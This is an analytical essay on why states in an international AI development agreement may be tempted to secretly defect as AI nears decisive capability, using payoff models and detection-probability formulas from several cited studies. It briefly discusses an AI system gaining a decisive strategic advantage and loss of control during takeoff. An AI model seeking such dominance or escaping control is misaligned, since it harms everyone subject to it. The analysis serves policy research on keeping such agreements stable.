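# Rising incentives to defect from an international AI monopoly as it nears decisive capability

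## The agreement, the prize and the ways to defect

In a negotiated AI monopoly, states agree either that only a joint authority may develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) or that each state may develop it only within limits they all enforce. Several proposals for such a monopoly have appeared since 2023, prompted by fear that an unchecked race, above all between the United States and China, would end with a system nobody can control or with one government or company holding power over everyone else. No state has signed such an agreement.

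Members of any agreement may cheat, but members of an international AI monopoly would arguably be more tempted to do so the longer it lasted. As AI approaches the point at which its holder could dominate the rest, the prize for reaching that point alone grows. The remaining work also shrinks until a single member could hope to finish it in secret, and the others may find out only when it is too late to punish the cheat. This last factor matters most, because even an enormous prize does not tempt a member that expects the others to stop it in time.

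### Decisive strategic advantage and takeoff

The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, or in Bostrom's words, achieve "complete world domination". He applied the term to an AI system, but it can be applied to a state with little change.

How large the lead must be depends on what the rivals have. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any present or future attack. So a state far ahead in AI but still within reach of a rival's nuclear missiles would be very dangerous and might still lack a decisive advantage. If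 the other members of an agreement stay at the agreed level, a defector can gain a given lead with less progress than it would need in an open race, where its rivals would also be advancing.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly automating AI research to far surpassing human experts, and a faster takeoff is simply a shorter one. Bostrom started the clock at a slightly different place, at human-level machine intelligence, and stopped it at radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary from a 2014 online reading group on the book, gives his three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind them stands a simple model:

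rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow during takeoff, at first because success attracts money and people. Later, past a point he called crossover, the system would do most of the work of improving itself, and each improvement would make it better at producing the next. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, but did not rule out a slow one. The summary disputes this argument, and says its most controversial step is the claim that crossover lies close to human level, or that growth turns explosive even before crossover.

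The other members of an agreement would have different options in each of the three cases. They could renegotiate, impose sanctions or build their own systems over decades, but over a few days they could do little that they had not prepared beforehand. Recent writers on AI agreements mostly have the middle case in mind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that substantially superhuman AI may follow within months or a few years once AI systems conduct AI research. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

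### Two forms of agreement

In a joint project, the members build frontier AI together and forbid anyone, including themselves, to build it elsewhere. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a body in 2023 and called it the Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. The project exists to advance frontier AI, and each advance brings all the members nearer to the prize and leaves less work for a member that defects to do alone.

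In a mutual limit, the members agree on a ceiling and each stays beneath it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, is a strict example. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic used to train a model). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in wide use when they wrote, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the ceiling. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

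A ceiling on computation only partly limits capability, because better algorithms and data get more out of the same number of operations. A model trained at the permitted scale in some later year would outperform one trained at that scale today. For this reason the draft also outlaws research that leads towards superintelligence and research that would undermine verification. The halt could last decades. The proposal rejects the alternative of the joint project because nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

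*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a looser kind of limit. The group, a small research organisation, offers it as a recommendation and not a forecast. In the story, the American and Chinese governments strike a verified deal and so delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, laid out four principles in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published:

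- Buy time, by replacing the explosive automation of AI research with progress at an ordinary pace.
- Make AI research wholly transparent, so that companies publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters.
- Spread AI widely, letting other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- Keep the whole thing reversible, so that a collapse of the deal would return everyone to roughly where they stood before it.

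Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and can verify what the others are doing, without a single world regulator. The deal starts with the United States and China and eventually includes every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Frontier AI advances slowly until the mid-2030s, when the parties pause at AI that outperforms top human experts. They can extend the pause indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The group itself gives Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening.

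The argument about shrinking distance still partly applies to a mutual limit, even though the frontier stands still or nearly so, because the means of passing the limit can keep growing. Kokotajlo himself points out that if the parties stop at the brink of AI that improves itself and the deal fails some years later, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times the computing power, and would go faster. If research sped up in strict proportion to computing power, which is a generous assumption, research that would have taken a year before the deal would take about five weeks with ten times the power and under four days with a hundred times.

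The fourth principle is meant to deal with this. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since it began. That addresses an open collapse, but a member that defects in secret can keep using its hidden chips until somebody notices. If the hidden share of the world's chips stays constant, the hidden stock grows as fast as the total.

### Ways to defect

In a breakout, a member exceeds the agreed limit, secretly at first, to gain a decisive lead before the others can respond. There are several ways to do this, which differ in what they require and how soon the others would find out.

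The most discussed way to defect is a covert project, an undeclared AI development programme run by a party to the agreement. The state keeps its declared laboratories within the rules and trains a more capable system elsewhere. The covert project needs chips that the inspectors have not counted, electricity, and researchers who will keep quiet. Kokotajlo's group believes that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared projects, though that depends on how much hardware the inspectors miss.

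A joint project also exposes its members to seizure, because some state must host its data centres. That state could send in troops and take the chips, the staff and the newest model in a day. Everyone would know at once, so the host would gain only if it could turn what it had taken into a decisive lead before the others responded. The planners of an international atomic authority had to consider the same danger in 1946. A mutual limit has no joint plant to seize, but a government could take a similar step. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and a government could expel the inspectors and use the chips for forbidden purposes.

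A member could defect more quietly by stealing the joint model. A trained model is a file of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, and copying it leaves the original in place, so the other members would not find anything missing. The thief would still need chips to run the copy and more chips to improve it, so theft would probably be the first step in a covert project.

Finally, a member can withdraw openly. On its own this gains little, because the announcement frees everyone else to start building too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate describes today's gap, not one under a future treaty, but it suggests how small a lead can be when both sides are building. A state that openly withdrew from a common limit would start with almost no lead.

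Secrecy changes this because the others go on complying while the defector advances. Each month of concealment gains the defector a month on rivals who keep to the limit, and leaves them less time to sanction, sabotage or match the project. A state might also combine the routes, working in secret until its lead looked safe and only then seizing the joint facilities or renouncing the treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore make it a key aim of their draft to assure each party that the others have no secret projects, and they give special weight to letting the United States and China each check the other independently.

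Cooperation itself can make a covert project easier. Scientists in a joint laboratory learn which methods work and which expensive experiments not to repeat, and they take that knowledge home. Plan A would go further and have the companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Kokotajlo argues that this openness improves safety research and makes unsafe practices and abuses of power easier to spot. But a hidden team could read the same publications and start from the shared frontier without publishing its own work.

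A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a related worry about a different scheme, which another reader had suggested. Under that scheme, AI research would be secret from the public, but Chinese researchers would work in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. If somebody then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would have it, and either could use it without the other's knowledge. The commenter asked how the deal could remain stable after that. The worry is strongest if such a discovery would need few chips. Another participant doubted that it would, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but gave no source. If that is roughly right, knowledge alone would not help a covert project much, and the agreement could allow a good deal of openness as long as the parties kept count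 of the chips.

Plan A encourages the spread of AI, which would put more countries at the frontier. More countries could then attempt a breakout, but more would also be close enough behind to respond to one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Any such agreement needs the consent of the United States and China, which have so far agreed to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

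Trump and Xi met again in Washington later that month. Their governments announced a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Neither statement, as quoted there, limits what either country may build. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was also unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought these results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. One reason he gave, as the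 American broadcaster VOA reported, was that China trails the United States but remains near enough to believe it can catch up.

Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding, and mentions no separate session of the new dialogue. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.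 This is a serious gap because the promise concerns the inner workings of two armed forces.

The signals on anything broader were mixed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA reported that he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

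## How the payoff from defection changes as the prize nears

Suppose that two states have signed an agreement of this kind and one of them is privately considering a covert project. Its choice depends on how it values four outcomes, which game theorists label with letters:

- T is its payoff from a breakout that the other state does not answer.
- C is its payoff from mutual compliance.
- R is its payoff from an open race.
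- S is its payoff from waiting while the rival advances.

A payoff is a number for how much a state values an outcome, counting its benefits, drawbacks and dangers. The scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons matter. If T > C > R > S, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual compliance to a race (C > R), but each does better by advancing, whether the other complies (T > C) or advances (R > S). Without monitoring, both advance and get R.

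### The required detection probability

Monitoring makes cheating a gamble. Let q be the chance of timely detection, meaning discovery of a breakout early enough for the other state's response to deny it success. If detection comes in time, the other state starts building again and the cheat gets R. Otherwise the cheat gets T. So as long as the rival complies, cheating is worth qR + (1 − q)T on average, and compliance pays at least as well if

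C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T

Solving for q gives the required detection probability, the lowest chance of timely detection at which compliance pays at least as well as a breakout:

required q = (T − C) ÷ (T − R)

The numerator is what a successful cheat gains over compliance, and the denominator is the difference that timely detection makes to a cheat. (Economists use a formula of the same shape for cartels.) The same quantity can take another form:

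required q = 1 − (C − R) ÷ (T − R)

Here C − R is how much better the agreement is than a race, and T − R is how much better a successful breakout is than a race. The requirement rises only if T − R grows proportionally faster than C − R.

A bigger prize therefore makes the agreement harder to keep only if the growth in the prize goes disproportionately to a state that breaks out. If all the payoffs became ten times as large, a cheat would gain ten times as much by succeeding but also lose ten times as much if detected, so the requirement would stay the same.

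### Putting numbers on the payoffs

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out the four payoffs for two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. He builds them from a few quantities:

- Y is the value a country places on survival, apart from any control over others.
- Z is the additional value of strategic control, which is the prize.
- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the country's share of control in a contested race. It keeps the same share under mutual compliance.
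- c is the total cost of developing the AI, and d is the smaller cost of pausing.
- p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a catastrophe when neither country advances, when one does and when both do.

The payoffs are then

C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d

T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c

R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c

S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Each line multiplies what the country would have by its chance of surviving, then subtracts the cost. A successful breakout gives the country all of Z, complying or racing gives it a share, and waiting gives it none. The catastrophe terms represent the danger from the AI itself, which alone can deter a breakout.

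Gan gives both countries the same values in his illustration: Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = ½, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, with catastrophe chances of 10%, 20% and 40%. Compliance is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. The same steps give T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6. The required detection probability is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.

At that level of monitoring, cheating breaks even on average, although it would escape timely detection about two times in three. A country that cheats gains only 0.7 over compliance when it escapes detection and loses 1.5 when it does not. The figure measures only the incentive to cheat. Gan points out that if a country cheated anyway, its breakout would still succeed about 68% of the time. A government that feared being the victim of a breakout would want far more monitoring than the formula requires.

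One country may also be more tempted to defect than the other. Gan tries cases in which the leader would hold 55% or 60% of control in a race. The follower, with its smaller share, gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to defect, so deterring it requires a detection probability of 38% or 43%, respectively, while the probability needed to deter the leader falls. The agreement must deter whichever member is more tempted, so on these payoffs an agreement between unequal members needs better monitoring than one between equals.

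### A larger prize

In his example, Gan sets Z, the value of control, at 4. The figures that follow, which are not his results, come from putting larger values of Z into his formulas and leaving everything else unchanged.

Doubling Z to 8 gives C = 4.3, T = 6.4 and R = 2.2, and raises the required detection probability from 32% to 50%. Doubling it again to 16 gives C = 7.9, T = 12.8 and R = 4.6, and raises the required probability to 60%. Each extra unit of Z adds 0.8 to the payoff from a successful breakout (T), 0.45 to the payoff from compliance (C) and 0.3 to the payoff from a race (R). So T − R grows faster than C − R, which is the condition the argument depends on.

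The required chance of timely detection rises more slowly as Z grows, though, and approaches (0.8 − 0.45) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3), or 70%, once Z is so large that the other terms hardly matter. A state with these values would comply if it faced a 70% chance of timely detection, however large the prize. The ceiling is below 100% because a race in this example is much more dangerous than a joint pause. If the chance of catastrophe were the same in every case, the ceiling would be 100%.

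The monitoring requirement rises most steeply at the start. When Z is below 2, a successful breakout is worth less than compliance, so no state is tempted to defect and the agreement needs no monitoring. As Z rises from 2 to 4, the requirement goes from zero to 32%. An agreement that states signed when control over AI seemed a modest advantage could therefore stop being stable without monitoring fairly quickly, before the prize came close to world domination.

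Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a harsher result by a different route. They consider an agreement that relies on tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips, which could prove to outsiders how the chips were being used. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. The agreement is stable if

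value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first defector wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as compliance and an uncontrolled race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state will comply so long as its chance of winning after defecting first is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think verification could keep the chance below that level, since rapid detection would leave the two sides in a roughly even race. But they find the result very sensitive to the value of winning, and call defection "extremely tempting" when winning is worth at least twice as much as compliance. At exactly twice, the limit under their inequality is 56%, barely above the 50% chance in an even race. Above about 2.2 times, even instant detection would not be enough to deter defection.

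This is consistent with the 70% ceiling because the two calculations treat compliance differently. In Gan's formulas, a compliant country keeps half of the control, so a larger Z makes compliance more valuable too. Even when Z has quadrupled to 16, a successful breakout is worth only 1.6 times as much as compliance, and the ratio never reaches 1.8. Aarne and Petrie hold the value of compliance at 1, so a complying state gains nothing when they raise the value of winning.

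Which result holds therefore depends on whether a government believes its agreed share will grow with the prize. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if states valued territory and resources in strict proportion to the amount, winning would be worth between 2 and 10 times as much as compliance, depending on how much a state expected to hold under the agreement. If states mostly wanted to keep what they had, winning would be worth little more than compliance. Their figure of 1.5 is a compromise between these views and is not based on any measurement.

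The required detection probability does not depend on S, the payoff from waiting, because the formula assumes that the rival complies. S matters once a state doubts this. If each side has a 70% chance of catching the other in time, then at Gan's original payoffs a state should keep complying unless it thinks its rival is at least 88% likely to be cheating already. With Z at 16, that threshold drops to 41% (again calculated from his formulas). A state that waits gets nothing from control, however valuable control becomes, so it loses more by being left behind as the prize grows. Mutual suspicion could then bring down an agreement that neither side wanted to break.

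A larger prize has an offsetting effect, because it gives the victim of a breakout more reason to respond, and a potential cheat can anticipate this. The threat to respond is credible only if R exceeds S, meaning the betrayed state would rather race than sit still. In Gan's example, that holds only when Z is above about 2.7.

Higher stakes can even make possible a bargain that would otherwise fail. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader and a laggard who both want to reach a transformative form of AI first. Neither knows how many discoveries it will take. In the bargain they study, the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one. If either breaks the deal, both race. In one set of calculations, the loser of the race suffers serious harm. Both sides keep the bargain when the laggard is two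 discoveries behind. When it is one behind, it prefers to race, and when it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm to the loser to a quarter, the bargain fails at every distance because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

The heavy cost of losing made R worse, which raised the value of the agreement relative to a race. The result does not carry over directly to a mutual limit, because in this bargain the laggard gives up the prize and the leader goes on to take it. It does show that rising stakes alone are not a reason to expect defection. But one of Stafford and Trager's conditions is that the chance of the next discovery being the last one needed must be low enough, so a large prize can sustain their bargain only while it is distant.

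### A nearer prize

The calculations on Gan's payoffs have so far assumed that a breakout succeeds whenever the others fail to detect it in time. That would be false for most of an agreement's life, because a hidden team ten years from a decisive system could escape every inspector and still fail.

Let s be the chance that an undetected sprint, a covert project's push to the end, succeeds. If it fails, suppose that the attempt comes to light and the two states end up in a race. A breakout now brings T only if it escapes detection and also works, which has a probability of (1 − q)s. Compliance pays at least as well if

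(1 − q)s ≤ (C − R) ÷ (T − R)

With Gan's original payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.68. While s is below 0.68, the agreement holds without any monitoring because the risk of failure is enough to deter defection. If s rises to 0.8, deterrence requires a 15% chance of timely detection. If s reaches 1, it requires the familiar 32%.

In that example, the temptation appeared because success became more likely, while the payoffs stayed the same. This part of the argument holds for any payoffs in the order T > C > R, because the required detection probability never falls as s increases, and it rises once s passes the limit.

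A growing prize and a rising chance of success also reinforce each other, as the table shows. Its figures are again calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Value of control (Z) | No monitoring needed while s is below | Required detection probability at s = 0.8 | Required detection probability at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 15% | 32% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 38% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% |
| Limit as Z grows | 0.30 | 63% | 70% |

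If Z is 4, a state that thinks its sprint has a 50% chance of succeeding would stay in the agreement even without inspections. If Z is 16, the same state would stay only if the chance of timely detection were at least about 20%.

The assumption that a failed sprint ends in a race is a strong one, because a covert project that fell short might close without being discovered. Stafford and Trager examine a similar case in a version of their model where the laggard can do research in secret. If the research goes badly, the laggard keeps receiving technology from the leader and is no further behind than before, although an accident can expose it. Suppose a failed and undiscovered sprint lowers the state's payoff by only 0.6, the difference between the costs of developing and pausing in Gan's example. The state would then be tempted to sprint earlier, at s = 0.46 instead of 0.68, and at s = 0.8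 the requirement would be 23% instead of 15%.

Adding s can also change which member is more tempted. On payoffs alone, the follower was more tempted because it expected less from a race. If the leader would hold 60% of control, the follower is tempted once its chance of success passes 0.57, and the leader once its own passes 0.83. But the leader starts closer to decisive capability, so it may pass its higher threshold first.

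In Gan's simulation, a follower that starts a secret project at the beginning of a three-year pause overtakes the leader. Once ahead, it can no longer learn from the leader, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Defecting is therefore worthwhile for that follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it can use the lead against its rival before either side finishes.

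### Why success becomes more likely near the threshold

The simplest reason is that less remains to be built. Suppose a covert team has an independent 90% chance of completing each remaining research step. It would finish ten steps 35% of the time, five steps 59% of the time, three steps 73% of the time and a single step 90% of the time. At Gan's original payoffs, defection would become tempting when the number of remaining steps fell from four to three. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any chain of uncertain steps, because each step that the members complete together, or that the rest of the field completes, leaves one fewer at which a defector could fail. A short sprint also gives inspectors less time to detect it, so q may fall just when it must rise for the agreement to hold.

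The knowledge that a defector takes from a joint project also grows with every advance. Growing computing power has a similar effect under a mutual limit. Gan shows that a secret project launched later in a pause catches up sooner. So s can rise for years while the visible gap between the parties stays the same.

Knowing what the final step requires may matter as much as any of this. Stafford and Trager compare the race for transformative AI with the race for the first nuclear weapon, in which a state gained little until it had made every breakthrough it needed for a bomb. A government that cannot tell how far it is from such a threshold must pay for a covert project without knowing when, or whether, it will bring a return. Stafford and Trager suggest that competition is fiercest when rivals know exactly what they must do to surpass each other.

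Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this formally in a preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and one parameter sets how uncertain they are about what superintelligence takes and whether anyone can build it. Certainty encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational, because uncertainty changes the odds of winning. The preprint plots two levels of uncertainty. By its formula, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82% of the time at the lower level and 68% at the higher. Neither level is based on real-world data, so the percentages show only the direction of the effect. Roussel and colleagues also find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

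A small lead may also matter more near the threshold. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory by more, and they find that such races are usually more dangerous. They study the risk of a disaster that would hit every state and do not model secret cheating. Still, in a decisive race, a few months of concealment could give a defector enough of a lead to win.

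States may also become surer of who would win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever develops it first. Both would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share. The reason could weaken even before then, because a state that puts its chance of winning at 90% is far less reassured by a guaranteed share than one that puts it at 20%.

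### What could offset the temptation

The members could make compliance more valuable as the prize grows. Suppose the agreement gave each member an extra benefit, such as medicines or cheap energy from the joint project, that it would lose by breaking out. To keep the required detection probability at 32% in Gan's example, the benefit would have to be worth about 0.8 when Z reached 8 and about 2.3 when Z reached 16. Compliance without the benefit is worth 7.9 when Z is 16, so the members would need to increase the value of compliance by nearly a third.

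That calculation assumes that a cheat loses the benefit even if nobody catches it. A secret cheat would more likely keep collecting its share. The same 2.3 would then lower the requirement at Z = 16 only from 60% to 47%, because only cheats caught in time would lose anything. Benefits work best when a state cannot enjoy them while building in secret. Joint safety research is a possible example. Gan considers an agreement that commits both countries to the same verified safety programme, which makes compliance safer but does nothing for a state that breaks out. In his illustration, this raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, which lowers the required detection probability to about 27%.

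The members could also direct benefits to the state that most needs persuading. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer concessions to a leader that was reluctant to sign. Concessions could also keep a member from leaving later, although they would give members a reason to exaggerate their temptation to defect.

Doubt about the last step may restrain a state more than any payment. Having fewer steps left raises s only if each is likely to succeed, and the last might be a problem that nobody knows how to solve. If a state gives itself only an even chance of solving it, s cannot exceed 0.5, however much of the other work is complete. At the original payoffs, such a state would not be tempted to defect. With Z at 16 it would be, but modest monitoring would deter it. However, a published result or a successful experiment could show that the last step is feasible. That would raise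 s for every member at once, and an inspection system designed for the earlier odds would then be too weak.

### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured the payoffs. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" his values for survival and control, and he also chose the other national values for illustration. A real inspectorate therefore cannot use any percentage derived from them as a target. The formula can show which assumptions matter: how much of a growing prize would reach compliant members, and how likely a sprint would be to work.

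Gan, like Aarne and Petrie, also treats a government as indifferent between a sure thing and a gamble with the same average payoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead describes a preference for a guaranteed share over the same percentage chance of getting everything, which favours compliance. Suppose a state values a secure half of control at 70% of the whole instead of 50%, and sees a race as an even chance of winning everything. In Gan's formulas, the temptation to defect at Z = 4 then disappears, and the monitoring requirement at Z = 16 drops from 60% to 25%. A government that preferred a small chance of total victory to a secure share would need more monitoring than the formulas give.

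In practice, defection could range from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, though they assume that the agreement collapses when either side detects any violation. A state could begin with private research that it might plausibly deny, learn from it how good its chances were, and then decide whether to sprint. It would face the choice between C and the gamble many times, with better information each time.

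A state's decisions also depend on contests among the people inside it, which Roussel and colleagues call nested games. An American administration faces an election every four years and may favour short-term decisions that run against the country's long-term interest. A prize fifteen years away would mostly benefit a later administration, while the present one would bear the cost of a covert project. When the prize is two years away, the leaders who authorise the breakout could expect to still be in office when it succeeds.

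## Whether shared danger removes the temptation

In the calculations so far, an unanswered breakout is worth more than compliance (T > C), but this assumption may be wrong. A state that rushes to superintelligence in secret could lose control of what it builds and destroy itself along with everyone else. If its leaders took this danger seriously enough, they would prefer mutual compliance even to an unanswered breakout. Whether they would prefer it depends on how the danger compares with the prize and on what they expect the other state to do.

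### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American race to superintelligence would be disastrous even if its advocates' assumptions are granted. The advocates assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack data centres and chip factories to prevent it. The advantage would also require a very rapid jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with slower progress, and a rapid jump would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

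They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state most prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than hold back alone (C > T > R > S in the notation above). In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, defecting alone 2, racing 1 and holding back alone 0.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state wants to cheat even when it is certain that its rival will comply, but in a trust dilemma it has a reason to cheat only if it doubts that its rival will comply. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same, which is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They expect inspections to matter mainly at the start, until the states have learned to trust each other. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the 11% threshold would rise to 50%.

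Most of these dangers come from an open race, which weakens the argument. They make R low, which is a good reason to sign an agreement, but a trust dilemma also requires T to be lower than C. A covert project whose rivals are all complying might avoid some of the dangers. For example, rivals would not attack a data centre they did not know about. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could keep such a project secret, but that is an argument about detection. A team with no competitor could also take more time over safety, although fear of discovery would hurry it. A ruler who already has few checks on his power may worry less about concentrating it, so long as he trusts the people running the project.

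The conclusion also depends on what governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security rather than expansion, which in Gan's formulas means a low value of control (Z) and so little temptation to break out. But they also quote Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They cite this to show why rivals would feel threatened, but it also suggests that some people would want control for more than protection.

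### A threshold for the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, works out when mutual restraint is stable, without assuming that it is best. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI, and the accelerated path gives less priority to reducing risk. One country is certain to get there first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both take the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers harms such as misuse, loss of control and war.

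A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival takes the baseline path | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country takes the baseline path | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival takes the baseline path, accelerating changes the country's payoff by

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

When c is smaller than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When c is larger, neither gains by abandoning mutual restraint alone. Mutual acceleration is also stable, although it leaves both worse off. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs have the same order as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. For mutual restraint to be stable, the danger only has to exceed the part of the first-mover advantage, A − B, that a country expects to gain by accelerating, which is at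 most half.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, so that accelerating brings an expected gain of 2.4 before its cost, c. If c is 2, a country facing a restrained rival gets 6.4 by accelerating and 6 by holding back, so it accelerates. If c is 3, it gets only 5.4 by accelerating, so it holds back.

Passing the threshold does not make restraint safe. A country should hold back only if the chance that its rival will also hold back is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c. When the danger, c, is 3, that minimum is 80%. For a 10% chance to be enough, c would have to be 24, eight times as large. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that the countries need ways to verify each other's commitments.

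They also examine a version with many rounds. In each round AGI arrives with some fixed probability, here called h, and until then the countries earn smaller returns from the AI they have. If each country sticks to one path throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

[h ÷ (1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r

where r is how much more a country earns per round from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. Take the example with c at 2, where acceleration is worth 0.4 more than restraint. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, an r of just over 0.02 is enough to keep the countries on the baseline path. If the chance is 50%, r must exceed 0.4. When the danger outweighs the gain, nearness has the opposite effect and makes restraint easier to sustain. So an approaching prize strengthens the temptation only if the danger was too small to remove it in the first place.

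The RAND model differs from a monopoly agreement in that even its baseline path leads to AGI, and no country cheats in secret. It also assumes that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two, an assumption that favours restraint.

### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He considers two states already in a race, each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. The quantities are:

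- π is the chance that the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend.
- V is the AI's total value if it is aligned.
- k is the share of that value that goes to the state that comes second (Tan writes S).
- D is each state's loss in a catastrophe.
- I is the cost to the state that deploys.

The payoffs are then

deploying first = (1 − k)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second = kπV − (1 − π)D

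The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because the catastrophe would strike both states. To find the point at which a state is indifferent between the two, Tan sets the lines equal. The loss then cancels, leaving

(1 − k)πV − I = kπV

V = I ÷ [(1 − 2k)π]

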